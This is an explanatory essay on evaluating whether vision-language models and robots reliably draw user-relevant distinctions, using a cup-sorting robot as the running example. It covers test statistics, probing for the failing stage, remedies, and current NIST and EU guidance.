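Kunievsky and Evans combine the shares into one index. They first work out how much of the variance explained by the request comes from intent, here 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. The index is the harmonic mean of that figure and the intent share:

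2 × 0.9 × 0.36 / (0.9 + 0.36) ≈ 0.51

In experiments, intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in two small Llama models and about 50% in three larger Llama and Gemma models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

Kunievsky and Evans point out that the index measures consistency, not correctness. A robot that can't detect chips and treats every cup as whole would leave a chipped cup alone when asked for chipped cups and set it aside when asked for whole ones. If it made these mistakes every time, whatever the wording, its index would be a perfect 1.

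Testers can vary the cup and the request together to check whether a robot can tell chipped cups from whole ones and follow the request. This gives four cases, in which a chipped or whole cup is paired with a request for chipped or whole cups. A robot that can't tell the cups apart but always follows the same rule gets exactly two right, because it treats both cups alike under each request. A robot that ignores the request also gets two right, because it treats each cup the same way under both requests. The pattern of errors shows which problem the robot has. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16.

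### How many pairs are enough?

If a robot passes all 50 pairs for a distinction, its true failure rate could still be several percent. Let p be the chance that it fails a pair. The chance of no failures in 50 independent pairs is (1 − p)^50, which drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 6%. If the robot handles chipped cups 100 times a year, it could put about six of them on the shelf. When a test produces no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the robot would have to pass 299 pairs without a failure.

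The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and come from conditions like those in the owner's kitchen. Fifty pairs of photographs of the same five cups provide much less evidence than pairs of 50 different cups. Generalized linear mixed models can account for photographs that share a cup. NIST, the US standards agency, applied such models to the benchmark results of 22 language models in its report AI 800-3 and found that this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

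An average over several distinctions can hide a serious failure on one of them. In the invented results below, each distinction is weighted by how bad an error would be and how often the situation arises. A distinction passes if the robot gets at least 48 of 50 pairs right.

| Distinction | Weight | Pairs passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or empty | 20% | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| Stained or clean | 10% | 49 of 50 | Pass |
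| Glass or ceramic | 10% | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| Chipped or whole | 60% | 31 of 50 | Fail |

The robot passed 90% of all pairs and three of the four distinctions, but its weighted coverage is only 40%. Someone who saw only the 90% pass rate might well approve it.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting AI agents, combines its scores with a geometric mean, so a zero in one area makes the total zero. This is a sensible safeguard against untested areas, but it does little to reveal the problem here. The geometric mean of the four pair scores is 88%, barely below the ordinary average. The method also allows cost weights, but with them the score is still 75%. The only reliable way to show the problem is to report each distinction separately.

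When a tester checks many distinctions, some can also pass by luck. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time on each of 40 distinctions, and the tester uses only 20 pairs for each. The chance of a perfect score on any one distinction is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so we would expect about five perfect scores. With 50 pairs each, that chance falls to about 0.5%, and probably none of the 40 would get a perfect score.

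To be 95% confident about many distinctions at once, the tester has to allow for a higher failure rate on each. One simple method divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of distinctions. If the model gets all 50 test pairs right for every distinction, the upper limit on its failure rate for each one rises from 5.8% when testing a single distinction to 8.4% when testing four and 12.5% when testing 40. The same problem arises when someone tries ten prompts or ten models and reports the best. The tester then has to retest the chosen prompt or model on pairs that weren't used to select it.

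### Finding the stage that failed

The cup robot failed on 19 pairs of chipped and whole cups. The tester should first look at the pictures as the model receives them, after cropping and shrinking. If a person can't find the chip in 12 of those pairs, the detail was lost in the camera or the shrinking, and those pairs don't need a probe.

In the other seven pairs, the chip is visible. The tester trains probes on photographs of other cups, with the usual controls, and applies them after the vision encoder, after the connector and in the language model. If the probes classify both cups correctly in all seven pairs at every stage, the robot probably encoded the chip but didn't use that information. In that case, the single line in the results table covered two faults that need different remedies.

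Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, offer a way of locating errors without training a probe for each concept. They divide an image classifier into an encoder and a head, which turns the encoder's vector into a label. CLIP then acts as a referee:

1. Take a picture that the classifier gets wrong and CLIP gets right.
2. Convert the classifier's vector into CLIP's space with a linear map plus a constant, fitted on other pictures.
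3. Let CLIP label the converted vector. If the label is right, the encoder kept the evidence and the head is at fault. If the label is wrong, the fault is probably in the encoder.

For a small classifier with ten classes, such as trucks and frogs, this method attributed about 40% of ordinary errors to the encoder and 60% to the head. On pictures altered to fool the classifier, it attributed about 90% of errors to the encoder. The 40% could be too high, because a poor map would make the encoder look worse than it is, and the method counts errors with both causes as encoder errors. It also relies on CLIP being right, so it would be little use for chips that CLIP doesn't represent.

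A tester can check any such diagnosis on faults whose cause is known. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) proposes a benchmark with separate cases for inadequate data, inadequate representations and representations that are good enough. For the robot, a tester could blur some photographs so heavily that no chip is visible. If the procedure still attributes the errors on those photographs to the language model, it isn't working.

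Researchers in automated driving safety have probed models for particular concepts. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) examined how well pedestrian detectors represent body parts and whether the representations favour certain sizes. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (2022) combined such probes with logical rules about partly hidden pedestrians and found that a single rule could reveal a substantial share of a detector's errors. A similar rule could stop a robot's arm whenever a probe detects a chip on a cup the robot is about to shelve. The probe would need its own test for missed chips and false alarms.

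### Choosing a remedy

| Finding | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| A person can't see the chip in the picture the model receives | Move the camera closer, use a sharper one or send a crop of the full-size picture |
| The chip is visible, but good probes can't find it after the encoder | Fine-tune or replace the encoder |
| Probes find it after the encoder but not after the connector | Retrain the connector or let it pass on more visual tokens |
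| Probes find it at every stage, but the robot acts wrongly | Change the request, teach a new word or fine-tune the later stages |
| The owner and the tester label the same cups differently | Ask the owner where the boundary is |
| No remedy works well enough | Don't let the robot do that task |

In the example, the tester moves the camera closer and photographs 50 new pairs. Suppose the robot now passes 44. In the six it fails, the chips are visible and the probes detect them, so the developer fine-tunes the language model and the action module on close-ups of other cups. On a third set of 50 pairs, the robot passes all of them. If the tester had used the original 50 pairs throughout, the perfect score might have meant only that the developer had tuned the robot to those cups. The other three distinctions also need retesting, because a camera close to the rim may no longer show how full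 the cup is.

A less familiar remedy is to teach the model a new word, which may help if the model has the distinction but no ordinary phrase brings it out reliably. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, and trained only the new words' input embeddings.

Each training example contained a question and a request for a certain kind of answer, using the new word instead of a description of that answer. It also included one response with the desired trait and one without, and training adjusted the word's embedding until the model favoured the first. The seven traits included flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The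 least successful word, for long answers, closed 36%. Giving this model ten examples in the prompt instead worked far less well.

Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. Replacing each word with the model's longer description of it closed 83% of the gap on average, so the description was often a usable definition. Replacing it with the first synonym the model offered closed only 25%. Some synonyms made little sense to people. For example, one synonym for the word for single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its responses from 42.9 sentences on average to 15.8.

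A new word is still part of the instruction, so it can't restore a lost distinction. The seven traits also concern the model's own writing, which it could already vary, rather than details in a picture. The experiments that fine-tuned VLMs to learn arbitrary names for squiggles are better evidence for pictures, but they changed more of the model than one embedding.

A robot that represents hairline cracks poorly can also ask its owner about a cup, as long as it can tell that the cup is a borderline case. If it represents cracked and sound cups identically, it would have to ask about every cup or none. Narrowing the robot's permitted use is often easier. The manufacturer could have it wash the cups and leave them on the counter for the owner to sort.

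### When does a pass expire?

A pass applies only to the version of the model and the set-up that were tested. *AgentAssay* warns that the same agent can behave very differently when it runs on a different language model. New instructions can also change the behavior of the same model. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which tests whether models admit to being AI when told to play a professional, recommends repeating the comparisons when the model or its prompts change, and reporting results for each context alongside the average.

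For the cup robot, a software update, a new camera or an extra line in its standing instructions would be reasons to run the pairs again. Reusing the old pairs makes changes easy to see, since any difference in the results must come from the robot. Some new pairs are also necessary, in case a developer has trained the robot on the old ones.

### What a pass leaves open

Contrast sets can show that a model draws a boundary in the wrong place, but Gardner and colleagues stress that these sets can't confirm that a boundary is right, because nobody can label every case near it. A representative sample lets a tester put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the conditions the sample covers, which may not include a chip on the inside of a handle.

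A pass also doesn't cover distinctions that nobody listed. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) deals with a related problem, which is that a decision system may leave out features people use to describe themselves. In its example, the system kept 149 of 150 features shared by everyone, 91 of 120 subgroup features and only 1 of 300 individual features. Of 100 new people, 79 reported at least one feature that nobody had mentioned before. Owners' wishes about cups are probably less varied than people's descriptions of themselves, but a list made with a few households will still miss some. The paper treats unfamiliar features as a signal to recalibrate the system. A manufacturer could likewise add a distinction to the list each time an owner's complaint reveals one.

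More testing can't remove this problem entirely. *Persistent Convolution* (2026) cites an estimate by RAND researchers that existing fleets of self-driving cars would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years of driving to demonstrate their safety. It proposes to supplement such tests by using topology to measure how well a model's representations separate concepts, but acknowledges that the measurement also depends on the number and variety of examples. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) regards measures of how many of a network's neurons the tests have activated as weak evidence of a system's safety, and favours tests against explicit requirements.

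With many commercial models, outsiders can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the internal vectors. They can still run every check that comes before the search for the faulty stage, since minimal pairs and *CheckList* need only the model's answers. They can also try crops of the full-size picture and new wordings. If the model succeeds with a crop, that suggests it had received too little detail before. If it succeeds on fresh pairs with a new wording, that shows it had already encoded the distinction.

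If every crop and every wording fails, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the distinction or doesn't use it. The outsider also can't train a new word's embedding without access to the embeddings. The developer could run probes on the outsider's test pictures and share the results, but the outsider would have to trust the developer to do it properly. Knowing which fault it is may not matter much for deciding whether to use the robot, because either one leaves the chipped cup on the shelf, but it matters more for deciding what to repair.

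### What do current rules and guidance require?

No current rule appears to require developers to list the distinctions their users need or show that a model encodes them. Much existing guidance would support testing for this, but most of it is voluntary and general.

Common practice is narrower than the guidance. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports a survey of practitioners on which properties they test, or should test, in machine learning models. Prediction quality, which includes accuracy, was by far the most common of the 128 answers. The next three properties, including speed and bias, each made up about 6%.

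In the United States, NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests of language models and agents. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organizations to design assessments that suit their own aims. A robot manufacturer could include minimal pairs in such an assessment, but it isn't required to. NIST has also begun testing models on data that their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will start with vision-language models.

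In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine governments and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that they define exactly what they are measuring, check that the test items cover the relevant tasks, use enough items and imitate real conditions. All of this applies to the cups. But the document covers automated tests of language models, mostly of their capabilities, and leaves out tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Its advice on selecting tests doesn't mention internal representations. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both internally and externally, but those standards apply to whichever evaluations a developer runs and don't specify which distinctions to test.

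*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to what an owner would want. Its draft criteria cover whether a model's performance carries over to the real world, whether any likely variation makes it fail, and whether the team considered the uncertainty of its results. In aerospace, *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes testing and monitoring vision models using concepts people can understand. It notes that an older standard, DO-178, is still mandatory for the safety-critical non-AI software around them.

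A household robot sold in Europe would probably count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly, and that the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation through further legal acts. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Until the Commission has adopted those acts, manufacturers may rely on standards made for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, expects the practical effect to depend on what the acts contain.
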